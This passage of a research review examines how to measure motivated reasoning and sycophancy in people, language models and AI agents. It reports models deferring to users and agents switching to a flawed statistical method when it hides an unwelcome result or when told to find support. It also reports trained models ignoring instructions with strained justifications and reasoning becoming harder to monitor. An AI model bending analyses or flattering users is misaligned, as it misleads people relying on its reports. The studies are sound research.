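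People who saw a real 1, 2 or 3 put the chance of Box 2 about 10 points higher than people who saw a worse number, after adjustment for the correct answer. In the control group, the difference was −0.3 points. The gap between these two differences was 10.1 points (standard error 4.6, p = .029).

#### Did people treat the imagined numbers as real ones?

Kozakiewicz took several steps to make the groups comparable. Before seeing a real number, people in that group looked at all ten possibilities for at least 15 seconds each, so both groups had thought about every outcome. Both groups answered on the same screen. Their answers followed the Bayesian benchmark about equally closely, rising by 0.90 points for each point of the benchmark with real numbers and by 0.87 with imagined ones, so the control group was probably not just answering carelessly.

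The groups also differed in their overall estimates. People put the average chance of Box 2 at 56% for real numbers and 50% for imagined ones, although the correct averages were almost the same (61% and 60%). This is the opposite of Lilley and Wheaton's result, in which real evidence had less influence than imagined evidence. Evidently, making evidence real can change how people use it in either direction, so a difference between real and imagined responses does not necessarily show a motive. Kozakiewicz's main comparison is safer because it tests whether that difference depends on the news being good, so a general tendency to trust real draws more would cancel out.

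Each person in the control group answered for good and bad numbers in turn and may have tried to treat them alike, while someone who saw only one number had no such reminder. This difference might not cancel out, because the wish to feel intelligent could have been present in both groups but easier for the control group to restrain. Kozakiewicz found similar results using only the first five or only the last five answers, but even five answers include both good and bad numbers. Asking each control participant about one imagined number would remove this difference, but it would require many more participants.

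#### Numbers that people had ruled out

The 10-point result includes only people who had given the number they saw some chance of being their rank. That leaves 173 of the 301 people who saw a real number, and only 50 of them saw a 1, 2 or 3. With everyone included, the contrast falls to 3.5 points (standard error 3.6), which could easily be chance.

Kozakiewicz excludes the other cases because Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe about a rank that one had considered impossible. In this task, however, it does, because the ball could have come from Box 1, and a person who had really ruled out the number should be certain that it did. A better reason to exclude these cases is that people who assign no points to a rank may only mean that it is very unlikely, and the experimenter cannot know how unlikely.

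When a number was at least two ranks outside the range people had considered possible, the pattern reversed. People who saw a real, good number trusted it 13.5 points less, relative to the control group, than the main effect of seeing a real number would predict (standard error 6.8). Kozakiewicz suggests that they found the news too good to be true. Only 20 people saw a real number of this kind, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain. If the reversal is genuine, an experimenter who averages over all news could find no bias even when people readily accept flattering news they find plausible. A new study should therefore state in advance how it will treat unexpected news, and recruit enough people to analyse it separately.

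## Measuring a language model's beliefs and its deference to users

Kozakiewicz could not show one person two genuine numbers, one good and one bad, without the first affecting the response to the second. A language model that keeps no memory between conversations starts each one from the same point, so an experimenter can give it good news in one and bad news in another. Deciding what to measure is harder, because it isn't obvious that a model has beliefs or wishes.

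### What counts as a belief

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use "belief" to mean a probability that a model reports when asked, and make no claim about what happens inside the model. A change in the reported probability of a claim, such as from 70% to 95% after the user voices an opinion, matters to anyone relying on the answer. The prior is the answer to a prompt without the evidence, and the posterior is the answer with it. A directional motive is then a tendency to shift answers towards a particular conclusion by more than the evidence warrants. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy when the conclusion is the user's.

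The simplest way to get a probability is to ask for a percentage. Because models usually choose their words partly at random, an experimenter can also ask the same question many times and average the percentages. Counting yes-or-no answers is riskier, because a model that puts the chance of rain at 70% might answer "yes" every time and appear certain. As a shortcut, Atwell and colleagues also asked models how many times out of ten they would answer yes. The resulting numbers fitted Bayes' rule worse, with an average error of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for stated percentages.

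With paired comparisons, the model doesn't have to state a percentage. The experimenter asks it which is more likely, that the claim is true or that a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls, 60 of them red, will be red, and varies the number of red balls until the answer switches. This is the matching method without the prize. Finding one probability takes many questions, and the experimenter should ask each in both orders in case the model tends to choose whichever option comes first.

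With any of these methods, repeated answers from one model can't be treated as coming from separate respondents. A thousand answers to ten questions show precisely how the model handles those ten, but they leave uncertainty about other questions because only ten were asked.

The percentage a model states may also differ from the confidence a user would infer from an ordinary answer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, therefore had two other models read each answer and judge what bet on the claim the answer's writer would consider fair. These judgements correlated at 0.77 with the consensus of human readers. The method estimates the confidence an answer conveys to users, but it can't distinguish whether the model changed its estimate or softened its disagreement to be polite.

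### What replaces payment

Paying people for accurate answers works because they prefer more money to less. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, argue that a similar assumption about a model is hard to justify, and that a simulated reward is hard to make credible. If an experimenter writes that accurate answers earn points, that statement is only more text in the prompt.

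Researchers check for consistency instead. The easiest check is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. Another is to test whether a model's answers follow the rules of probability. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on sets of related forecasts. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half the sets usually broke a rule. When they asked all the questions in a set in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

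If the experimenter asks each question in a separate conversation, the model's answers are independent but often incoherent. In a single conversation, the model can fit later answers to earlier ones, much as Lilley and Wheaton's participants stuck to opinions they had already given. Even if the answers are coherent, a directional motive may have distorted the likelihood ratio.

Yamin and colleagues compare a model's reported beliefs with its decisions. In one conversation the model gives the probability that a patient has a disease, and in another it decides what to do about the same patient. For example, the model might report 30% for each of 200 patients and decide to treat 100 of them. If 40% of the treated patients turn out to have the disease and only 20% of the others do, the decisions contain information that the reported 30% leaves out. The researchers found such discrepancies in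 medical tasks, though they were small for the strongest models.

Models also make plain errors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that the updates of larger and more capable models correlated more closely with the Bayesian ones. Conservatism can go undetected in a correlation, because a model that always made half the correct update would still correlate perfectly. Filbry and colleagues measured the distance from the correct posterior and found that models that had to answer immediately were often far off. Recent models that could reason first came very close when the prompt supplied all the probabilities. An experimenter who finds a bias in quick answers should therefore check whether it remains when the model can reason before answering.

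### BASIL step by step

BASIL is a method for separating sycophancy from reasonable updating. In one task, a model reads part of a negotiation and gives the probability that it will end in a deal. Another model has written a short scenario that would make a deal more likely, such as both speakers being willing to compromise. The first model reports how likely this scenario is if there is a deal and if there isn't. Atwell and colleagues then calculate

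benchmark odds = reported prior odds × (reported chance of the scenario with a deal / reported chance without one)

If the model gives a deal a 40% chance, and gives the scenario a 60% chance with a deal and a 20% chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the benchmark is 67%. A model that reports 75% after reading the scenario has moved 8 points further than its own estimates imply. The experimenter can calculate this without knowing how strong the evidence really is.

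The benchmark is sensitive to small errors when the model reports small probabilities. In a second task, the model judges whether a behaviour is socially acceptable, and the evidence is the country where it happens. The model must estimate the chance that an acceptable act takes place in, say, Egypt. A sensible answer is about 1%, and rounding it up to 2% doubles the likelihood ratio. Across the experiments, about 6% of the benchmarks were undefined and 17% implied complete certainty.

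BASIL measures deference by comparing the model's posterior under three prompts, without using this benchmark. The neutral prompt asks the model to suppose that the scenario happens. The third-party prompt reports that someone with a common first name believes there will be a deal because of the scenario. The user prompt states the same belief with "I believe" in place of the name.

The table gives the average shifts in log-odds for six models on three tasks. In the third task, the models judged whether actions were moral. The models answered in percentages, with randomness turned off.

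| Model | Neutral to third party | Third party to user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

Every model moved further towards the opinion when it came from the user, and all six shifts in the last column are statistically clear. The shifts differ greatly in size, as one of 0.069 would take a model from 50% to 52%, while one of 1.163 would take it to 76%. The size also depends on how the answers are obtained, since averaging five randomly varied answers reduced the largest shift to 0.350.

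The middle column is harder to interpret because the wording of the evidence changes along with the opinion. The neutral prompt presents the scenario as fact, whereas the third-party prompt gives it only as someone's reason, which a model might doubt. That doubt could hide some of the opinion's influence. Only the speaker changes between the last two prompts. But the speaker always expects the outcome to happen, so the experiment can't show whether models defer equally to a user who doubts that it will.

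Atwell and colleagues also asked whether deference moves models further from the Bayesian benchmark. It increased the error when the neutral answer was already too high and reduced it when that answer was too low. This is largely arithmetic, because raising an answer that is already too high increases its error.

They then trained the smallest Llama model on its own most Bayesian answers. The user's extra influence fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the influence of a third party rose from about zero to 0.657. Much of the deference had moved to the third party, so the small remaining gap between user and third party overstates how far the training fixed the problem.

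### Is a user's opinion better evidence than a stranger's?

BASIL treats the user's extra influence as sycophancy, which assumes that a user's opinion is no better evidence than a third party's. This is doubtful in some of its tasks, because the user might know the people in the negotiation or live in the country in question. A speaker who reports that "Tom believes" something may also be hinting that Tom is wrong. If a model treats users as right 60% of the time and named strangers as right 55% of the time, the two opinions have likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 1.22, and the gap in log-odds is 0.20, the same as Phi-4's. A modest difference in trust could therefore explain the smaller shifts in the table. To explain the largest one, a model that gave strangers' opinions no weight would have to treat users as right 76% of the time.

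The comparison could also miss some sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only one person's opinion may suggest that the user shares it. Deference to the user would then affect the third-party answer too.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied the claim's source. As in BASIL, the models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and other apparently credible sources far more often than either. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their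 answer usually sided with the source.

In another experiment, prompts told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases, which counts against the idea that models adjust their answers to please whoever is reading. The result doesn't show that the weight models give to users' claims is reasonable, because training that rewards agreement could teach a model to overrate those claims no matter who reads the answer.

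Low deference can also reflect a general resistance to correction. On a set of questions that included some the models had first got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when a credible source offered a warranted correction, Opus accepted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues removed the 1,000 numerical weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers. This reduced sycophancy but also made the models less responsive to good sources. A test of deference therefore needs a control in which the model receives evidence it should accept.

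The best fix for BASIL would be to state the same record of accuracy for the user and the third party, such as 60% correct on earlier questions. Any remaining gap would be much harder to attribute to a difference in trust.

Botas and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing 349 claims about the world on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and by removing prompts that contained new evidence. Their score is 100 times the slope of the model's expressed log-odds against the user's. Among the leading models of August 2026, it ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2 in ordinary conversation. At a score of 28, an undecided model moves to 65% when the user goes from undecided to 90% sure.

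Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered, so following the user's request is a poor excuse for repeating the claim, and the result should concern anyone who uses agents to analyse data. But a model can write what the user asked for and still give a different probability if asked directly, so the higher scores aren't clear evidence that its belief changed. The rankings are more reliable than the exact scores, because in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one of the two prompt-writing models than on those written by the other.

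### Repeating human experiments on models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the materials from four political experiments, which had 8,558 human participants in total. One was the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues on the 2007 energy law. Of the other three, one concerned technologies such as fracking, another concerned oil drilling and immigration, and the third concerned tax cuts and education. Pate and colleagues call the models "base" models because they had no assigned persona.

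Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions by average support for each policy and compared the models' rankings with the human ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical. Only three of the 22 correlations they could calculate were positive and statistically clear, and the highest was 0.529. They conclude that the models do not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

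The models may still have reasoned with a directional bias that looks nothing like the human one. The manipulations may also have failed to create any motive, because asking people to justify their party affiliation reminds them of a loyalty they already have, and a model without a persona has no such loyalty.

Missing answers are another problem. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few in every one. Refusals often depended on the condition, so even when a model gave enough answers to compare, they may not be a fair sample. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because the refusals happen after assignment.

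### What a persona changes

Pate and colleagues contrast their result with studies that told models whom to imitate. Dash and colleagues (2025) assigned models traits such as political affiliation and gender, and Cho and colleagues (2025) assigned them an occupation and a goal. Both studies found behaviour resembling motivated reasoning. But when Pate and colleagues added demographic personas to one of their experiments, the models still did not match the human results.

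Giving a model a persona is a poor way to assign it a motive because the persona also brings beliefs. A model told to answer as a Republican may adopt the party's preferred conclusions, but also its supporters' typical estimates of crime and their distrust of certain newspapers. Even an unbiased Republican with those priors would respond differently from a Democrat. Personas can also change ability. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that models scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tasks when they answered as a physically disabled person than when they answered as an able-bodied one.

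Telling a model to play a partisan may also create a demand effect, since the model may imitate motivated reasoning to fit the role. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models formulas for different ways of updating beliefs, including a motivated one, and the larger models could follow them.

Personas do let an experimenter combine beliefs and preferences freely, which human samples rarely allow. For example, a persona can hate the death penalty but think it deters murder, like the participants Lord and colleagues excluded. Using all four combinations of belief and preference lets the experimenter separate their effects. The experimenter would have to check that the model keeps the belief distinct from the preference, by asking how likely it thinks deterrence is before it sees any evidence. Pate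 and colleagues cite work showing that models can fail to reconcile conflicting traits within a persona.

### Late evidence in old trials

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the order of evidence affects models' decisions. They took criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 and split the evidence into three rounds. Models acting as the court decided after each round whether to convict. The most incriminating evidence came first in one version and last in the other.

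Cheng and colleagues report that models convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when prompted to update as Bayesians. They interpret this as a tendency to discount later, weaker evidence that contradicts an earlier commitment, and compare it to motivated updating in people.

The order effect is the gap between the two versions after the final round, when the model has seen everything. Only that round provides a fair test, since the versions contain different evidence until then. After the first round, GPT-5 with Bayesian instructions convicted in 87% of cases in one version and 22% in the other, but a Bayesian court would also have convicted more often after hearing the most incriminating evidence. A fall in convictions when weaker evidence arrives isn't a sign of bias either.

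Even that gap would not indicate a directional motive, because the court had no reason to prefer a conviction. Resisting evidence because it contradicts an earlier verdict is confirmation bias. Some of the effect might not depend on the content of the evidence. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models weigh evidence according to its position in the prompt. To test for a motive, an experimenter could keep the order of the evidence fixed and tell the model, either before or after the evidence, that it must write the prosecution's closing speech.

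### Running the median design on a model

Thaler's design with uninformative messages would avoid many of these difficulties, but none of the experiments by Atwell, Shapira, Botas, Pate, Cheng and their colleagues uses it. Shapira and colleagues come closest by stating how accurate a source is, but their messages are informative.

The experimenter would first need numerical questions that the model can't answer from memory, such as questions about obscure statistics or events after its training, and would have to turn off web search. To find the model's median, the experimenter asks in a series of fresh conversations how likely the answer is to be above a certain number, and adjusts the number until the model gives a probability of 50%. Unlike a human subject, the model wouldn't remember the earlier questions. This procedure addresses the main weakness of Thaler's human experiments, their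 sensitivity to small errors in the stated median. If rewording the question keeps changing the model's median, the question is unsuitable.

The experiment also needs an outcome for the model to favour. Assigning the model a goal may not work, since *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. A test of sycophancy could give the stake to the user. The prompt might explain that a coin toss has decided which side of the median the answer must fall on for the user to win a bet. The user's hope is then not evidence about the answer, unlike the opinions in BASIL. The experimenter should find the median with the information about the bet already in the prompt, in case it changes the model's estimate.

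The model then reads a message that the answer is greater or less than the model's median. The message is equally likely to come from Source A, which is always right, or Source B, which is always wrong. In separate conversations, the model judges each message for a user on each side of the bet. Without a directional bias, it should give Source A the same probability whether or not the message favours the user.

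A model that answers 50% to everything would also pass. To check for this, the experimenter can replace the median with a number that the model thinks is 75% likely to be below the answer. The correct probability for Source A is then 75% after "greater" and 25% after "less".

A model that reasons at length might recognise the puzzle and calculate the answer, as Filbry and colleagues' results suggest. It would pass the test but might still favour welcome news in ordinary conversation. The experimenter should therefore run the task with and without reasoning. Some conversations should ask only for a new estimate of the number, which makes it less obvious that the task is a probability problem.

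## Testing whether an AI agent bends its analysis

An AI agent, meaning a model that can run code and use other tools, has much more room to search for a convenient answer than a model that answers a single question. Given a dataset, it decides which records to include, which statistical methods to try and when to stop. Any of these choices could steer the analysis towards a particular result, but the agent leaves a log of them, which human analysts rarely do.

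Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical numbers under different labels. In the medical task, an agent received 20,000 made-up health records and had to decide whether an exposure causes pharyngeal (throat) cancer. The files labeled the exposure COVID-19 vaccination, "Exposure X" or regular alcohol use.

There were two parallel tasks. In the first, agents used returns from at least 12,000 polling places to judge whether fraud had shifted an election margin by more than 0.5 percentage points. The true shift was about 0.9 points, and the election was labeled as being in the United States, an unnamed country or Venezuela. In the second, agents used 843 historical cases, expert assessments and simulation results to judge whether an invasion would probably succeed. The true probability of success was 58%, and the invasion was labeled as China against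 Taiwan, one unnamed state against another, or Turkey against Cyprus.

The four agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Yang had each one analyse ten versions of each dataset five times under each label. That made 1,800 runs, or 50 for each agent under each label.

### Measuring the priors

Before these runs, Yang asked each agent which of two claims was more likely, for example that alcohol increases the risk of this cancer or that vaccination does. Each topic had three claims, which made three pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders, with nine wordings of the question and three of the claims, for 162 comparisons per topic. All four agents ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of cancer and vaccination as the least likely. They also considered fraud more likely in Venezuela than in the United States, and success more likely for Turkey than for China.

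This method ranks claims in a way that doesn't depend on one wording, but it doesn't give their probabilities. An agent that always chooses the alcohol claim over the vaccination claim might think their chances are 95% and 1%, or 51% and 50%. Yang uses a standard statistical model to convert the choices into scores, but the scores measure how consistently an agent chooses one claim, not how much likelier it thinks that claim is. Without probabilities, Yang cannot calculate a Bayesian benchmark like the one in BASIL.

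In the medical data, where the exposure really was harmful, GLM-5.2 concluded that it caused cancer in every run where it was labeled alcohol but in only 12% of those where it was labeled a vaccine, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap was 84 points for Claude and 70 for Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol reached much the same conclusion under every label. The other two tasks generally showed smaller gaps in the direction of the agents' priors, and GPT's conclusions clearly shifted only in the election task.

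An agent can reach different conclusions from identical data without making a mistake. The medical instructions ask for the agent's "best causal interpretation", and alcohol is a known cause of throat cancer. A forecaster who ignored what is known about Taiwan and Cyprus would be doing a poor job. Yang accepts that the differences in conclusions are compatible with Bayesian reasoning, and therefore looks at how the agents analysed the medical data.

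### Reversing what the flawed method does

The health records include characteristics from before the exposure, such as age and earlier illnesses, as well as the number of doctor's visits and medicines afterwards. An analyst who wants the full effect of the exposure should adjust for the earlier characteristics but usually not for the later ones, because the exposure may have changed them. If the exposure makes people ill, and ill people see a doctor more often, comparing only people with the same number of visits hides some of the harm.

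In the first dataset, the sound method shows that exposure multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.8 to 1.9. The flawed method, which adjusts for the later visits and medicines, makes this effect look smaller and can hide it entirely. Yang then built a second dataset in which the exposure has no effect on cancer. The sound method correctly finds no effect there, but the flawed method can falsely indicate harm.

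An agent might have an honest reason to treat vaccination and alcohol differently, such as a belief that vaccinated people see doctors more often and so have their cancers found sooner. That reason would apply in both datasets, because they have the same labels and variables. If the agent instead prefers the flawed method for vaccines when that method hides a harm, and for alcohol when it produces a false one, its choice of method must depend on the result.

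The table shows how often each agent chose the flawed method for its final answer.

| Agent | Harm is real: alcohol | Harm is real: vaccine | No harm: alcohol | No harm: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM show the reversal, though Gemini's consists of four runs in one dataset and six in the other. Claude shows half of it, because its preference for the flawed method in vaccine runs disappeared when there was no harm to hide, and so evidently depended on the result, but it never chose the flawed method to make alcohol look dangerous. Yang reports these choices only for vaccination and alcohol, so no neutral control shows how often each agent makes this error without a strong expectation. GLM's 40% in the first column suggests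 that the rate may be high, because the flawed method there worked against GLM's belief.

The agents also tended to work longer after a surprising result. After the sound method showed a harm, Claude ran another 4.5 commands on average if the exposure was vaccination and another 1.1 if it was alcohol. When the sound method found no harm, Gemini and GLM ran more commands for alcohol than for vaccination. Yang counts Claude as reversing here too, but its averages were nearly the same, at 1.7 for alcohol and 1.5 for vaccination.

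When the exposure was harmless, Claude concluded in 24% of runs that alcohol caused cancer and in none that vaccination did, although it used the sound method for both and its average estimates were nearly the same. It seems to have estimated the effect fairly and then combined that estimate with its prior beliefs, as a Bayesian would.

Yang finds that GPT often applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results, but this consistency did not make it accurate. When the exposure was harmless, GPT reported a harm in 26% of vaccine runs, 40% of Exposure X runs and 32% of alcohol runs.

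### A Bayesian could produce the same reversal

Yang argues that a Bayesian's choice of method might differ between alcohol and vaccination, but that the difference should be the same in both datasets. This holds for an agent with settled views about the methods, but not for one that is unsure which method is valid, because an implausible result is then evidence against the method that produced it.

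Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the sound method is valid, and that otherwise the flawed one is. It gives vaccination a 5% chance of causing this cancer and alcohol 95%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the valid method always gives the right answer. If the sound method finds a harm and the flawed one doesn't, then

odds that the sound method is valid = prior odds that it is valid × prior odds of harm

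For vaccination, the odds are 4 × 1/19, a probability of 17%, so the agent should switch to the flawed method. For alcohol, they are 4 × 19, a probability of 99%. In the dataset without a harm, the sound method finds nothing, so the last factor is inverted. The agent should then trust the sound method at 99% for vaccination and 17% for alcohol. Its choice of method reverses completely, even though it wants only the truth. Anna judged the consultant in the same way when his answer about the bus line surprised her.

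Prior beliefs could also explain Claude's half-reversal. If Claude were only 75% sure that alcohol is harmful, its trust in the sound method would still be 57% after that method found alcohol harmless, so it would have no reason to switch. It is also reasonable to search longer after a surprising result, since an agent that is already 99% sure of its answer gains little from another check.

The defence fails if the agent has little doubt about the method. Someone who starts out 99% sure that the sound method is valid should still be 84% sure after it finds that vaccination causes cancer. An experimenter could show the agent the list of variables without any results, and ask which method it would use and how sure it is that the method is valid. Combined with the agent's probability for the claim itself, these answers would give a Bayesian benchmark for its choice of method. An agent that should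 be 84% sure of the sound method, but abandons it in most runs, is giving its prior too much weight.

Yang's experiment with clearer instructions bears on this question but doesn't settle it. GLM-5.2 received one version stating that the aim was to find the total effect of the exposure, and another that also stated more plainly that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. The gap between its conclusions about alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 points with the original instructions to 72 with the first version and 54 with the second. The gap between its estimated odds ratios fell from about 0.41 to 0.33 and then to 0.15. A Bayesian would respond this way because the instructions removed some of its doubt about the method, but an agent that wanted to clear vaccines might do the same because the instructions made the flawed method harder to defend.

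Even if an agent did give its prior too much weight, this would be confirmation bias as defined here. Yang defines motivated reasoning as selective analysis that protects what one already believes, and never varies what the agent wants separately from what it believes. The labels may change both what the agent believes and what it wants. A developer may have trained a model to avoid spreading false claims about vaccines, which could give it a reason to avoid a conclusion regardless of what it believes. This could explain Claude's pattern too, since it bent the analysis to clear vaccines but not to blame alcohol.

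The agent's choice of method is a problem for people who rely on the agent, whatever the reason for the choice. A health official who asks what the records show will treat the answer as new evidence and combine it with existing knowledge about vaccines. If the agent has already used that knowledge to choose its method, the official counts the knowledge twice.

### Assigned beliefs and assigned instructions

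In other experiments, researchers tell the agent what to believe. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing views on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 for its report. On immigration, the gap between the effects reported by agents told to hold opposite views was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

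In Miao and colleagues' log, agents with opposite views got nearly identical results in the opening round. The gap grew as they saw results and decided what to try next, and it grew again when they picked a model to report. If the agents had differed in which methods they preferred from the start, the gap would have appeared in that first round. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, so it did not depend on a real effect.

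Reading the final reports would not have revealed the problem. An independent AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and in 78% of a smaller sample, at least two of three human experts found none. These results show how an analysis can bend, but the assigned view may also have signaled to the agents which role to play, as a persona does, so the results don't establish that the agents' own beliefs or wishes were the cause.

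Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating belief from purpose in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran Claude Code and Codex, two agents that write and run programs, on the same immigration question. A prompt that gave the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. These results disagree with those of Miao and colleagues, perhaps because the models were newer or because the study compared one assigned view with a neutral prompt instead of with the opposite view.

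Alizadeh and colleagues also told agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The agent left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. This looks like obedience, since the agent did what the prompt asked and nothing indicates that it came to believe the hypothesis. The experiment also gave agents the view and the instruction separately, so it cannot show what happens when an agent believes one thing and has a reason to find another.

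### Crossing the prior with a goal

The missing experiment would measure an agent's prior and then assign its goal at random, as experimenters do with people. Some agents would then have a reason to reach a conclusion that contradicts their prior, such as finding an exposure harmless when they had considered it dangerous.

The table shows which method two kinds of agent would choose in Yang's first dataset, where the flawed method hides a real harm.

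| Prior that the exposure is harmful | Assigned goal | Bayesian unsure of the method | Agent swayed only by its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Find no harm | Flawed | Flawed |
| Low | Find harm | Flawed | Sound |
| High | Find no harm | Sound | Flawed |
| High | Find harm | Sound | Sound |

If agents want vaccines to be safe and expect alcohol to be blamed, then Yang's vaccine and alcohol runs correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table, where both kinds of agent make the same choice. The two kinds choose differently only in the middle rows. The second dataset reverses every entry, so using both datasets also reveals an agent that simply prefers one method.

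Invented chemicals would make the agent's priors easier to control. The prompt could say that either 2 or 18 of 20 similar chemicals had caused cancer. In a separate conversation, the experimenter should then ask how likely the new chemical is to cause cancer, both with and without the assigned goal in the prompt. If the goal changes the agent's answer before it has seen any data, the goal has become part of the prior, like Carla's wish.

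#### Giving an agent a goal

Promising an agent a reward in the prompt may not make it want a particular answer. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), agents playing auditors estimated a figure in a company's accounts, and another person then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence. The agents often gave way to colleagues, but they revised their estimates less when the challenge came with a career benefit, and they named the offer as a threat to their independence. An experimenter who expected the reward to create a motive might see no bias and conclude that the agent was immune, when the reward had only made it suspicious.

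Training can give a model a more lasting goal. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. They rewarded one copy for recommending risky options and another for recommending safe ones. When later told to do the opposite, both copies increasingly ignored the instructions and wrote strained justifications for doing so. Howe and Carroll had chosen the direction of the bias, which Yang could not do.

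The same method could train two copies of an agent, one rewarded for reporting harm and the other for reporting none. But the copy rewarded for reporting harm may come to believe that most exposures are harmful, so the experimenter must measure both copies' priors again after training and compare the copies on exposures where their priors still agree. Training might instead create only a habit of writing "harmful". To check, the experimenter could ask each copy, after its analysis, to tell a different reader who wants only accuracy how likely the exposure is to be harmful. If the copies have seen the same results and their answers still differ, the goal has probably affected more than their reports, though a strong habit could carry over to these answers too.

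#### Continuing one run in two directions

An experimenter can copy an agent in the middle of its work, which is impossible with a person. After the sound method has produced its result, the experimenter saves the run and continues it twice, telling one copy that the client hopes for a finding of harm and the other that the client hopes for none. A coin toss decides what the client wants, and the agent should know this so that it has no reason to treat the client's hope as evidence. Both copies have the same evidence and history of choices. Other runs could state the client's hope at the start, which would show whether it also affects what the agent looks for.

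This comparison needs more runs than Yang used for each label. With 50 runs per group, an experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability takes about 400 runs per group, and more if runs on the same dataset resemble each other. Miao and colleagues' runs cost about $1.68 each, so two groups of 400 similar runs would cost roughly $1,300. The experiment also needs more than one task, however many runs it uses, because an agent may have learned how to handle one familiar statistical trap.

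### When is a hint evidence?

Yang relied on commands and, where the developer made it available, written reasoning. Such records may miss more of what matters in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. They called a model's reasoning motivated if it switched to the hinted option. They then trained a probe, a separate program, to predict these switches from the model's internal activity. For their main tests, they removed answers that openly mentioned an expert's hint or one hidden in the question's formatting.

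The probe predicted switching better than chance before the model wrote any reasoning. Given one case in which the model would switch and one in which it would not, the probe ranked them correctly 65% to 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In telling switched answers from answers that had agreed with the hint all along, this early probe did about as well as another language model that read the finished reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

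In one model, middle-layer activity revealed the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, hardly at all halfway through, and almost perfectly again near the end. This is consistent with the model returning to the hint as it settles on an answer. But information about the hint was also present when the model didn't follow it, so its presence alone doesn't show that it determined the answer.

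Switching to a hinted answer can be rational. One kind of hint was a statement that an expert had indicated the answer. Suppose a model gives its first choice a 70% chance and the hinted option 10%, with the other two options sharing the rest. If experts choose correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise pick each wrong option equally often, the hint multiplies the hinted option's odds against each other option by 12. This raises its probability to 57%, so the model should switch. In the experiment, the hints pointed to every option in turn and so carried no information overall, but the models could not have detected this.

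Another hint was a formatting tag that labelled an option as correct. A model that follows the tag may be cheating, but it has good reason to think the answer is right. The most effective hint was a made-up earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already chosen the option, followed by a user request to explain its reasoning. The earlier answer is some evidence, but the request also encourages the model to defend it, so a switch to that option could come from trust, obedience or a tendency to stay consistent.

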